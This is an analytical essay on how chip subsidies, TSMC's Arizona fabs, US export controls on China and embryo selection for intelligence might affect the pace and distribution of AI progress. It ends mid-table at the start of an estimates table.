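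US investment in factory buildings of all kinds rose from $70 billion a year in the second quarter of 2021 to almost $150 billion by mid-2024. Congress passed two other large spending laws in the same period, so this total doesn't show what the CHIPS Act did. *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025) separates the Act's effect on jobs with two difference-in-differences comparisons. The first compares 149 counties that already had a chip facility with 752 that had high-tech employers but no chip facility. The second compares the 83 of those 149 counties that had a fab with the 66 whose chip facilities did other work, such as design.

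| Comparison | Extra chip jobs per county | Increase in chip jobs | Extra construction jobs per county |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counties and other high-tech counties | 110 | 12.7% | 136 |
| Fab counties and other chip counties | 180 | 11.8% | 203 |

Multiplying the per-county estimate from either comparison by the number of counties gives about 15,000 to 16,000 chip jobs nationally. The industry's main trade association, which was lobbying for the subsidy, had forecast 42,000 in May 2021. The study probably underestimates the effect somewhat, because it leaves out new fabs in counties that had no chip facility before.

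Chip jobs in the affected counties started to rise in the third quarter of 2021, just after the Senate passed an earlier version of the bill and about a year before President Biden signed the final one. They levelled off around the time of the signing. Share prices of chipmakers with US plants jumped the day after a senator filed the earlier bill, but barely moved after the signing. An analyst who used the year before August 2022 as the baseline would have found almost no effect, because companies had already hired most of the extra workers by then.

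The global chip shortage could also explain the hiring, but Erten and colleagues doubt it because the shortage was already acute in late 2020, months before hiring picked up, and chip employment in Canada showed no similar jump. Their evidence is reasonable, though Canada's chip industry is very small.

A county can gain chip jobs without producing more AI chips. Some of the new staff were probably planning future plants, and companies may have hired others to be ready if the money came. The government didn't complete its first major awards until November 2024, and the county data end in early 2025. Recipients include Texas Instruments and GlobalFoundries, which don't make the most advanced AI processors. National chip employment fell sharply after mid-2024, so even this early effect may not have lasted.

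### Six years in Arizona

TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, shows the next links more clearly. In May 2020, TSMC announced a single $12 billion fab there that would make 20,000 wafers (silicon discs that each hold many chips) a month (TSMC, 2020). It added a second fab in December 2022 (TSMC, 2022). In April 2024, when the US government proposed a grant of up to $6.6 billion, TSMC expected both fabs to open later than planned, and the Arizona Commerce Authority gave the end of the decade as the date for a third. The table shows how the schedule changed.

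| Date of schedule | First fab in production | Second fab in production | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 2024 | not yet planned | $12 billion |
| December 2022 | 2024 | 2026 | $40 billion |
| April 2024 | first half of 2025 | 2028 | $65 billion |
| January 2026 | already running | second half of 2027 | $165 billion |
| December 2026 | already running | third quarter of 2027 | $265 billion |

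The first fab began volume production in late 2024, as TSMC (2025) confirmed when it raised the planned investment to $165 billion. The original date was right, and the April 2024 revision was slightly too pessimistic. The second fab is running a year ahead of its 2024 schedule. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026) calls this the original schedule, but TSMC had first promised production in 2026.

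Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the third fab should receive its equipment in September 2027 and that workers were already preparing the site of a fourth. On 4 December 2026 President Trump broke ground on a further phase. TSMC's plans for the campus now include 12 fabs and packaging plants and a research centre.

TSMC predicted when its fabs would open to within a year or two, but the planned investment grew 22-fold, so a 2020 forecast of the policy's effect would have been about right on timing and far too low on size. The Straits Times' *Trump touts TSMC investment in US chip plant to support AI boom* reports that Trump put the current total at $365 billion at the ceremony, but that a company spokesperson said it was still $265 billion.

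It is hard to tell how much of this investment the subsidy caused. Trump credited his tariffs, while The Straits Times credits the CHIPS Act. But TSMC announced the first fab two years before the Act passed, with a promise of support from the federal government and Arizona. It said then that future US investment policies would be "crucial to the success of this project", so it may have expected a subsidy, as the firms in the jobs study did. By January 2026 it had another reason to build quickly. Focus Taiwan reports that TSMC brought the second fab forward because American customers wanted chips sooner.

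The grants come to about a tenth of the cost of the first three fabs and 2.5% of the current total. The tax credit could matter more, since 35% of a $20 billion fab is $7 billion, slightly more than all of TSMC's grants. According to Erten and colleagues, the credit covers only projects that start construction by the end of 2026, and the December groundbreaking came 27 days before that deadline. The timing may be a coincidence, but companies often rush to start construction before a tax credit expires, and starting sooner wouldn't by itself mean they build more fabs.

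How much the fabs help AI also depends on what they make. TSMC's Arizona site already produces Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which AI developers use heavily, but it also supplies Apple with 100 million chips a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). The site also uses older technology than TSMC's most advanced fabs in Taiwan. It was making 4-nanometre chips when TSMC started making 2-nanometre ones in Taiwan, and it won't start 3-nanometre production until 2027.

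### More chips, or the same chips somewhere else?

If TSMC would otherwise have built the same fab in Taiwan, an Arizona fab adds nothing to the world's supply of chips. TSMC's plans offer some evidence for and against this. It plans its capacity several years ahead from what customers expect to need, then decides where to build, which suggests a subsidy mainly changes the location. But when it added $100 billion to its Arizona investment in July 2026, it was also building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and adding 3-nanometre fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. It therefore probably hadn't cancelled one site to pay for another.

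Taiwan may also be running short of electricity for new fabs. The Tribune reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, worries about whether the island's power supply can keep up. Taiwan's economics ministry replied that there was no need to worry, but gave no figures to support its projections. If Wei is right, some of the Arizona fabs would not have been built in Taiwan, so the subsidy has added capacity. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* forecasts that supply will stay tight for three years, so customers would probably buy the extra chips.

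In *Industrial Policy, Location Choice, and Firm Performance in High-Tech Manufacturing*, Zhuo and Tiew used data from 2004 to 2015 to model how chip buyers choose among manufacturers, and then simulated moving Fab 14, one of TSMC's large Taiwanese plants, to the United States. Building it there would have cost $1.2 billion more, which subsidies as generous as the CHIPS Act's could roughly cover. But the US fab would also have earned $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion less, whether or not the model included US export controls and Chinese tax subsidies.

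Most of the lost profit comes late in the fab's life. At first, few rivals can make the newest chips, and being close to American customers helps offset higher costs. Later, more companies can make the same chips, demand for them shifts to Asia, and the US fab loses orders. TSMC now expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 later. The later losses matter less for AI than for TSMC, because AI developers mostly want the newest chips. But they suggest that a one-off grant can get a fab built without making it permanently competitive.

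Tariffs reverse the result. When Zhuo and Tiew added US import tariffs to the model, moving the fab raised its profit by $5.9 billion compared with leaving it in Taiwan, because tariffs made foreign competitors' chips more expensive. However, the model assumes that buyers order the same number of chips whatever the price, while an AI lab with a fixed budget would buy fewer if prices rose.

Suppose a tariff raises the price of AI chips by 20%, and chips make up half the cost of a data centre. The same budget then buys about 9% less compute. By the delay formula, this sets AI back 11 days if effective compute grows 24-fold a year and 25 days if it grows fourfold. A tariff that brings fabs to the United States can therefore also slow AI, at least until the new fabs open.

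A few companies dominate advanced chipmaking, so they build less capacity than would be best for buyers. In Miao's model, a subsidy leads them to build more. In normal times the extra chips reach buyers everywhere through trade. Miao finds that a 25% US subsidy, the rate of the original tax credit, raises consumer welfare in other regions by 4.6% if there is a 20% risk that trade breaks down. About 70% of that gain comes from faster innovation in chipmaking.

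This is the best evidence that subsidising fabs in one country could speed up AI worldwide, but it is indirect. Miao estimated demand partly from sales of computers, phones and tablets, and welfare doesn't measure AI progress. Zhuo and Tiew point out that the model lets companies adjust their capacity freely over time. Real fabs take years to build, so the benefits would arrive later than the model implies.

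A rough upper limit is easier to estimate than the effect itself. According to Hartware, which cites Taiwan's *Commercial Times*, TSMC expects to have about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips in the United States by 2030. If none of this US capacity would have existed without US policy, TSMC makes all AI chips, and AI gets its usual share of the output, the policy would raise the supply of AI chips by 43%. Once the extra chips had built up, AI would be about six weeks ahead of where it would otherwise have been if effective compute grows 24-fold a year, or three months ahead if it grows fourfold. If TSMC would have built four-fifths of that US capacity in Taiwan anyway, the lead would be only 7 to 16 days.

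Extra processors can become usable AI hardware only if there is enough memory and packaging, and both are already scarce. TSMC has no US plant for advanced packaging yet, though it plans to build some.

### Who makes the chips and who uses them

Policymakers often care more about their own country's share of AI than about its worldwide pace. Some AI policy observers doubt that chip factories matter much for this either. They argue that if AI soon begins to improve itself rapidly, factories planned now will open too late. If it improves gradually, chips will go to whoever pays most, and companies can rent computing power in other countries. In that case, they say, a trade restriction acts like a tax, raising prices for the buyers it targets without cutting them off. They expect the countries that use AI best to gain most, much as countries that built industries with oil did better than many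 that pumped it.

Defenders of chip policy reply that this overlooks the years in between. A chip factory takes two to three years to build in Taiwan and about four in Arizona, so a decision today can affect who has compute in five or six years. That matters to people who expect AI research to become automated in the 2030s, but not to those who expect it in 2027.

They also reply that chips, unlike oil, come from very few suppliers. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. A buyer that both companies refuse to supply has few other options. Controls can also matter without blocking every chip, because if two countries have equally good AI models, the one with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies.

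After these replies, one sceptic who had argued publicly that chip production hardly matters accepted that export controls probably matter, but still doubted that subsidising production does. Renting compute abroad was harder than the sceptic's argument had assumed. Buyers also care who made a chip, because they can't reliably check the finished product for hidden security flaws.

That distinction seems right for as long as trade continues. The replies show that control over the supply of chips matters, but a country can have plenty of chips without making them. Most of the world's advanced AI computing clusters are in the United States, even though TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan. Moving a fab from Taiwan to Phoenix increases the American share of production but hardly changes the American share of compute if the same companies buy the chips.

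The CHIPS Act also tries to affect China's share directly, by stopping the companies it subsidises from expanding chipmaking there. In Miao's model this can backfire. If trade breaks down and foreign companies have no fabs in China, Chinese chipmakers have the whole Chinese market to themselves, which gives them more money and more reason to catch up. The restriction might still slow them overall if it keeps foreign know-how from reaching them. Whether it slows them or speeds them up depends on how much know-how it blocks, how large the Chinese market is and how likely trade is to break down.

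### If Taiwan stopped exporting chips

Location matters much more if Taiwan's chips stop reaching the rest of the world, for example in a war or blockade. Hartware reports that by 2028 only about 20% of TSMC's capacity will be outside Taiwan. In Miao's model, the 25% subsidy rate is best for the United States when the risk of a trade breakdown is about 35%, and it raises US welfare by 6%. Faster innovation accounts for only 15% of that gain, and Miao concludes that protection against a breakdown is the main reason to subsidise fabs.

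Suppose TSMC makes all AI chips, and Taiwan exports none for a year in which compute would otherwise have grown fourfold. Labs would keep the chips they already had. If all of TSMC's fabs were in Taiwan, compute would stop growing, and AI would fall 5.2 months behind, or a full year if algorithmic progress also had to wait for compute. If 30% of production were in Arizona, compute would still nearly double, and the delay would be 2.8 months, or 6.4 months if algorithmic progress had to wait.

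In this example, moving fabs to Arizona would save at least 2.4 months of progress, even if it added no chips to normal supply. With a 10% chance of such a year, the average saving would be about a week, similar to the gain from extra capacity if TSMC would have built four-fifths of the Arizona fabs in Taiwan anyway. Nobody knows the probability, so this average is mainly an illustration. The saving also depends on the Arizona fabs being able to operate without Taiwan, which makes the planned US packaging plants particularly important.

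Past supply shocks suggest that recovery would be the hardest part to forecast. In July 1993 an explosion at a Japanese chemical plant cut off at least 60% of the world's supply of a resin that memory-chip makers needed. Manufacturers found plenty of substitutes within a week, but the memory shortage lasted until the end of 1995, mostly for other reasons.

In October 2011, floods in Thailand hit a region that made about a quarter of the world's hard drives. Industry commentators expected recovery to take three months to a year. Backblaze, a cloud storage company, found that its cost per gigabyte took two years to return to its pre-flood level.

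Branwen expected the price of storage to go back to halving every year from its higher level, and published predictions to test this. At that rate, a dollar would have bought 79 gigabytes by August 2014, but it bought only 33. Mergers had reduced the industry to three manufacturers, so the floods may not have caused all of the slowdown. The delay formula also assumes that growth, in this case of compute, returns to its old rate after a shock. If AI chips recovered as hard drives did, a year without Taiwan's exports would set AI back by more than the formula implies.

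## What did chip export controls do to Chinese AI, and was it foreseen?

The United States has imposed a partial cutoff of this kind on China since 2018 through export controls, which limit what companies may sell abroad. These controls are probably the best-documented test of an indirect effect on AI, because researchers have taken measurements at nearly every link in the chain from chipmaking machines to chips, AI models and the services people use. By late 2026 the controls had severely held back China's chip production. They had affected the quality of its models much less, and it was unclear how far they limited the number of people those models could serve.

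### The rules and the ways around them

In 2018 US officials began urging the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling its most advanced machines, which print chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. SMIC would otherwise have received its first EUV machine in 2019, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). In October 2022 the United States restricted AI chips and more of the tools for making them. Officials had seen that larger training runs kept producing better models, and reasoned that AI labs would need the best chips to keep up.

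Each rule left some way of getting compute, and later rules closed several of them. The October 2022 rules limited how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China to stay under that limit, and the US government restricted those too a year later. By then DeepSeek, the Chinese lab best known abroad, had access to H800s, which it used to train its V3 and R1 models.

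| Date | New restriction | How Chinese firms kept some access |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | The most advanced chipmaking machines | SMIC used older machines, at higher cost |
| October 2022 | Leading AI chips and more chipmaking tools | They bought the chips Nvidia had redesigned |
| October 2023 | The redesigned chips | They bought weaker chips, rented chips abroad and imported others illegally |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory | They stockpiled memory before the rule took effect |
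| November 2026 | Large rentals of computing power abroad | At least one lab is looking for capacity in Europe |

The Trump administration has also loosened the rules, allowing sales of Nvidia's H20 and the stronger H200. According to the Asia Society, supporters of the change called these chips outdated and wanted to keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, expected the H200 decision to help Chinese firms train frontier models in the short term. But Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that on 22 April 2026 the US commerce secretary confirmed Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, because the Chinese government wouldn't let companies buy them. Predicting the supply of chips therefore required predicting China's response as well as the American decision.

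### From machines to chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output will have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s (a 2022 chip), compared with 23 million for Nvidia's output. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's total, and the top of Epoch AI's range is 6%. One reason for the gap is that SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips without EUV machines, fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips.

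Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. In August 2026 it held the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 by early 2028. A separate Epoch AI comparison gives it only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Memory is now Huawei's main bottleneck. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory in the last months of 2024, before the US controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips Huawei makes this year, half will use slower memory, and about a third will depend on the stockpile or on illegal imports. Only about 240,000 will use high-bandwidth memory from Chinese factories. If Huawei had to rely on that source alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's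 through 2028. The stockpile delayed much of the controls' effect by about two years, so anyone who judged them at the end of 2025 would have seen Huawei's production still growing fast.

More memory alone won't close the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that in 2026 Nvidia can get 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and that Nvidia's chips have 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte. Multiplying the two gives a gap in output of almost 200 times. The actual gap is smaller, because this figure leaves out the stockpile, the illegal imports and the slower memory. By 2028 the memory gap should shrink to 11 times, which would cut the total gap to about 30 times if nothing else changed. But Nvidia's chips are improving faster and should by then have nine times as much compute per gigabyte, so the total should fall only to about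 100 times.

Forecasters have predicted who would lead more accurately than how many chips Huawei would make. In mid-2025, US commerce officials told Congress that Huawei would produce only 200,000 AI chips that year. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gave Huawei's reported target as 400,000 and noted that the company might miss it. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei produced 800,000. The figures may differ partly because people counted different things, since many of those 800,000 chips contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

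Blablová and Rahman's main forecast was that China would stay at least one generation behind in hardware unless the controls eroded or China solved several technical problems in record time. The forecast has held so far. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's and expects the gap to last until at least 2030.

### From chips to models

Chinese AI models have stayed much closer to their American counterparts than Chinese chips have. Several organisations measure the gap between models by matching a Chinese model to an older American one with about the same ability and counting the months between their releases. One is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a model from Z.ai, a Beijing lab also known as Zhipu. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports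 similar work by Britain's AI Security Institute, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives a more recent estimate.

| Source | Date of estimate | Chinese models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 onwards | Leading models | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
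| NDTV, on the British institute | July 2026 | Leading open models | 4 to 7 |
| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Leading models | up to 9 |

Other analysts report that the gap has almost vanished. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index called it "effectively closed" after finding the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that in October Bloomberg Intelligence found a similar gap on another benchmark.

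Both kinds of figure can be correct, because scores bunch together on tests where every leading model gets nearly everything right. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on a set of advanced high-school mathematics problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private software test, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI's overall scale implies that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high, so it would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance of solving.

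The estimated gap also depends on the choice of tests. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, but eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI chose its tests in advance and kept some private, so developers could not easily train for them. But The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the agency may have a political agenda, and notes that an independent index showed a steady gap while CAISI found a widening one.

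Release dates probably make the American lead look smaller than it is. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic often take months. Comparing public models therefore means comparing China's latest work with older American work.

Even so, a nine-month lag is shorter than the difference in chips would suggest. The delay formula puts a lab with a twenty-fifth of its rival's compute about a year behind if effective compute grows 24-fold a year, and 28 months behind if it grows fourfold. Chinese labs have done better partly because they never had to rely on Huawei alone. Blablová and Rahman found that developers had used Western hardware to train more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024.

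### How Chinese labs made up for missing chips

The most obvious substitutes for Nvidia's banned chips were the weaker ones it could still sell to China. China legally imported about a million of these in 2024, five times as many chips as Huawei reportedly made that year. Other chips arrived illegally. A front company also obtained more than two million processors for Huawei from TSMC before the supply stopped in 2024. AI Frontiers reports that the United States enforced the controls much less effectively than most observers expected.

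Labs could also use Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting time in foreign data centres. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, relies heavily on this. It has released a major model about every six months, and someone with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that the interval could stretch to a year or more if it lost all its foreign computing power (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). This is an anonymous insider's guess, but it is about as direct a statement as anyone has made of how much compute matters to a Chinese lab.

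More efficient methods let Chinese companies do more with the chips they had. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported training a model at the level of GPT-4 for $5.6 million. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) describes how this challenged assumptions about what frontier AI requires. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that Anika Somaia, a Google DeepMind employee, says Moonshot built its training software because it didn't have enough chips.

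Another substitute is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one, whose owner has already paid for much of the compute. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of Kimi K3, its July 2026 model, and credits changes to the model's architecture. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* says distillation clearly contributed but is nowhere near the full explanation. It also notes that K3's unusually large size explains many of its gains.

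Huawei's chips have been the weakest substitute for training. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that DeepSeek postponed a model after government officials encouraged it to use Huawei's technology. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's, but it might catch up faster than Huawei's chips do, because labs that use it find faults that Huawei can fix.

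In the autumn of 2026, distillation and renting compute abroad both became harder. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model in November and missed the date. Tom's Hardware attributes the delay to reduced access to chips, but the new rule on foreign data centres took effect only on 19 November. Reuters' source blamed the delay so far partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation, and said the rule could now push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The two restrictions may affect different stages of development. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that limits on distillation hurt the later stage of training and so slow updates to existing models, while limits on compute hurt the huge first stage that a new flagship needs.

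The November rule covers arrangements larger than the equivalent of about 750 H100s. It will take time to work, because some operators that already provide such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue. Measuring its effect will also require separating it from that of the distillation crackdown. Moonshot has begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's become harder to use.

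### Serving users

Scarce chips might limit how widely people use Chinese AI even if the models are good. After releasing R1 in early 2025, DeepSeek restricted outside developers' access to it, presumably because it couldn't meet demand. That year, a senior executive at Tencent's cloud business suggested that a shortage of advanced chips could slow the adoption of AI or make it more expensive. Access was also patchy when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026.

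Yet up to 80% of China's AI chips may have been idle in 2025, according to media reports that AI Frontiers cites. Many were in medium-sized data centres that weren't stable enough to serve AI models at scale, some of them run badly by state-owned firms. A country can therefore have idle chips and a shortage at the same time, so the number of chips it has is a poor guide to how many users it can serve. AI Frontiers also says the controls may have caused some of this waste by persuading state-owned firms that buying AI chips was a political duty, but it calls the evidence weak.

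A shortage of computing power may also help explain why Chinese labs publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which lets other people run the models on their own computers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, attributes about a quarter of China's willingness to allow this to a lack of computing power for serving customers, and the rest to the Chinese government's failure to see how dangerous AI could be. That split is his impression, and his employer competes with these labs.

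The controls had a clearer effect on China's sales of AI infrastructure abroad. By mid-2025 the only known deal to export Huawei's AI chips was a plan to install 3,000 of them in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later retracted the announcement.

### Did the controls produce China's open models?

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) looked for a broader response among Chinese developers. If losing access to American technology makes open models more attractive, these developers should turn to them when Washington announces new restrictions. The study counted "forks" on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A fork is a copy of a project that a developer makes to use or change it.

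Jin and colleagues examined the weeks around four US policy events: the CHIPS Act in August 2022 and the export-control rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They compared language-model projects with other projects, and Chinese developers with American ones. Around the events, forks (copies) of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week among Chinese developers, or about one extra copy every seven weeks, and by 0.012 among American developers, or about one every 19 months. The difference was largest around the rules that directly restricted advanced chips.

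These results show an association, and Jin and colleagues claim no more than that. The study identifies countries only by the time of day, assigning every fork made in the first 18 hours to China and those in the last six to the United States. If the clock is Coordinated Universal Time, which GitHub's public records use, the "Chinese" hours include the whole European working day and the morning in New York. A worldwide surge of interest in language models would then add more forks to the Chinese series because it covers three times as many hours. That alone probably wouldn't produce a twelvefold difference, but it makes the figure hard to interpret.

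Four events is also a very small sample, and other things happened around them. One of the four, the CHIPS Act, was mainly a subsidy law. Another came in December 2024, when DeepSeek reported its cheap training run, and that news would have led developers to copy language-model code even if the United States hadn't changed its rules. Comparing language-model projects with other software doesn't remove this effect, because the news affected only the language-model projects.

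Even a clear causal effect on forks wouldn't show that the controls caused China's open models, because developers who copy code are responding to models that labs have already decided to publish. The Chinese government was promoting open collaboration in 2015 and added open source to its national digital strategy in the five-year plan that began in 2021, before the chip controls of October 2022. Chinese labs might have published their models anyway to win users abroad, as smaller competitors often do.

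The study also finds that Chinese researchers published more on saving compute after October 2022, relative to American researchers. This fits the idea that scarcity encourages efficiency. However, the study compares the number of these papers, not their share of all AI research, so general growth in Chinese AI research would produce the same pattern.

### A lasting lead or faster self-reliance?

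People who think the controls worked compare today's China with one that could have bought EUV machines freely. In AI Frontiers' account, SMIC would have bought many of these machines after 2019 and, with heavy government funding, become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. China's memory makers would also have done better. By this comparison, the controls have deprived China of most of an advanced chip industry. Epoch AI thinks Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

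The first step in this counterfactual is well supported, because SMIC was about to receive a machine. The later steps assume that SMIC would have learned to use the machines well and that the United States would not have interfered. A large SMIC would have added chips to the world's supply, but according to AI Frontiers it would also have driven down profits and led Western firms to invest less. The controls may therefore have widened the American lead, and they may have either sped up or slowed down AI progress worldwide.

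Critics argue that if China had kept buying from Nvidia, which had about 90% of the Chinese market before the controls, its labs would have had little reason to write software for Huawei's chips or to use compute more efficiently. The Cipher Brief argues that the controls gained time but also created a separate Chinese industry, and Brookings (2025) suggested that they might be accelerating China's progress in AI.

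In this second counterfactual, China is probably too passive. The government named AI hardware as a national weakness in 2017 and has since put large sums into chips. The most quoted evidence for self-reliance is the share of AI chips that China supplies for itself, which rose from below 10% in 2020 to 41% in 2025, according to Eye on China. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the share rises when imports fall, even if domestic output doesn't change. Suppose a country makes 10 chips and imports 90, and a ban then cuts its imports to 15. Its self-sufficiency rises from 10% to 40%, although it makes no more chips and has only a quarter as many to use. China's output did grow, which explains part of the increase, but the percentage alone doesn't show how much.

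The controls accelerated Chinese AI only if the efficient methods that scarcity encouraged were worth more than the compute that Chinese labs lost, and the labs were unlikely to find those methods otherwise. The labs' leaders don't act as though this were true. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", and labs still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them. Efficient methods work on large clusters as well as on small ones. The controls have therefore probably slowed Chinese AI progress, though by less than the difference in chips would suggest.

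Both readings can be right, but about different periods. Epoch AI expects Huawei to start stacking the circuits of its AI chips in layers in 2030, which could partly make up for its lack of EUV machines. The American lead in compute will have counted for more if AI takes over AI research before then, but if that takes until 2040, the Chinese chip industry that the controls encouraged may matter more than the years when chips were scarce.

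### Did anyone predict this?

It is hard to judge how well the designers of the October 2022 rules predicted their effects, because accounts of what they expected come largely from later writers. Three years on, The Cipher Brief describes the plan as an attempt to "put the brakes on China's tech ambitions", which has no deadline or probability. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* warns that a policy like this can drift without well-defined measures of success. The designers were right if they expected a large lead in chips, but wrong if they expected an equally large lead in models.

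The Metaculus workshop's 2023 story put China at least five years behind by 2026. That was far too long for models, but much closer for chips, where Huawei trails Nvidia by three or four years. Such expectations rested on the idea that more compute makes better models, which has held up fairly well. The larger error was probably about how much compute Chinese labs could still get and how much they could gain from distilling American models.

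Critics of the controls don't have a much better record. Brookings suggested that the controls were backfiring in January 2025, after DeepSeek's success, so this was more an explanation than a forecast. In April 2026, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* argued that export controls alone would largely fail to slow Chinese AI. Seven months later, people close to Moonshot and Z.ai described delays that they blamed partly on American restrictions. If Moonshot's next flagship does slip to the middle of 2027, as one of them expects, Chatham House's prediction will look worse, although safeguards against distillation will be partly responsible for the delay.

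More recent forecasts have suffered from vague wording. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Days later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which early assessments placed level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but behind the best American models. K3 didn't reach the frontier, so it didn't strictly refute the forecast, though many people thought it did. But the forecast hadn't specified how close to the frontier a lab with little compute could get.

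Two forecasts from a public exchange in June 2026 were easier to check. Shen, in *Is China AI ready to match Anthropic's Fable 5?*, reports that Zhipu's founder expected a Chinese model to match Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 before the end of 2026, while Elon Musk thought the first quarter of 2027 more likely. Zhipu's next flagship model may now miss the founder's deadline.

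## Can the effect of biomedical advances on AI be forecast?

The forecast by Zhipu's founder can be checked about six months after it was made. Biomedical research takes much longer to affect AI, because it works through people who aren't alive yet or discoveries that nobody has made. Parents might choose embryos likely to grow into more capable adults, some of whom would work on AI. Scientists might learn to copy a brain into a computer, or brain research might give AI researchers ideas for better algorithms.

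### What embryo selection can add

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, and parents can have them tested before choosing one. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) considered the effects of choosing for intelligence. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) explains their method. They assumed that siblings' IQs vary around the parents' average with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, near the cautious end of a range from 7 to 11, and simulated 10 million couples. The best of ten embryos was on average 11.5 points above one picked at random. This matches a direct calculation, since the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.54 × 7.5 is about 11.5.

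Parents would gain that much only if they could read the relevant genes perfectly. In practice they would use a polygenic score, which adds up thousands of genetic variants and weights each by how strongly it goes with the trait in people already tested. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, modelled how the gain depends on the quality of the score. The variance of the score among siblings is half what it is among unrelated people, so their model implies

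expected gain = m × 15 × r / √2

Here *m* is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten, 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and *r* is the correlation between the score and ability, so *r*² is the share of the variation in ability that the score captures. Shulman and Bostrom's figure implies a share of 50%.

The polygenic scores available in 2019 captured about 4% of the variation in intelligence. In Karavani and colleagues' simulations, choosing among five embryos, a typical number for IVF, raised the child's expected IQ by about 2.5 points, and choosing among ten raised it by 3. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Branwen estimated that the best possible score of this kind would capture a third of the variation and add 9 points. A sceptical essay, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, used more recent data on siblings to put the ceiling at 14% of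 the variation and 6 points. It notes that when one person takes an IQ test twice in a month, the two results differ by 8 points on average.

In September 2026 the American company Nucleus Genomics announced a score that it said could optimise embryos for 14 IQ points. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that 14 points is the expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. Parents who don't select would get an average embryo, so the gain from selection is half that gap, about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five.

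| Estimate | Share of variation captured | Gain from the best of ten |
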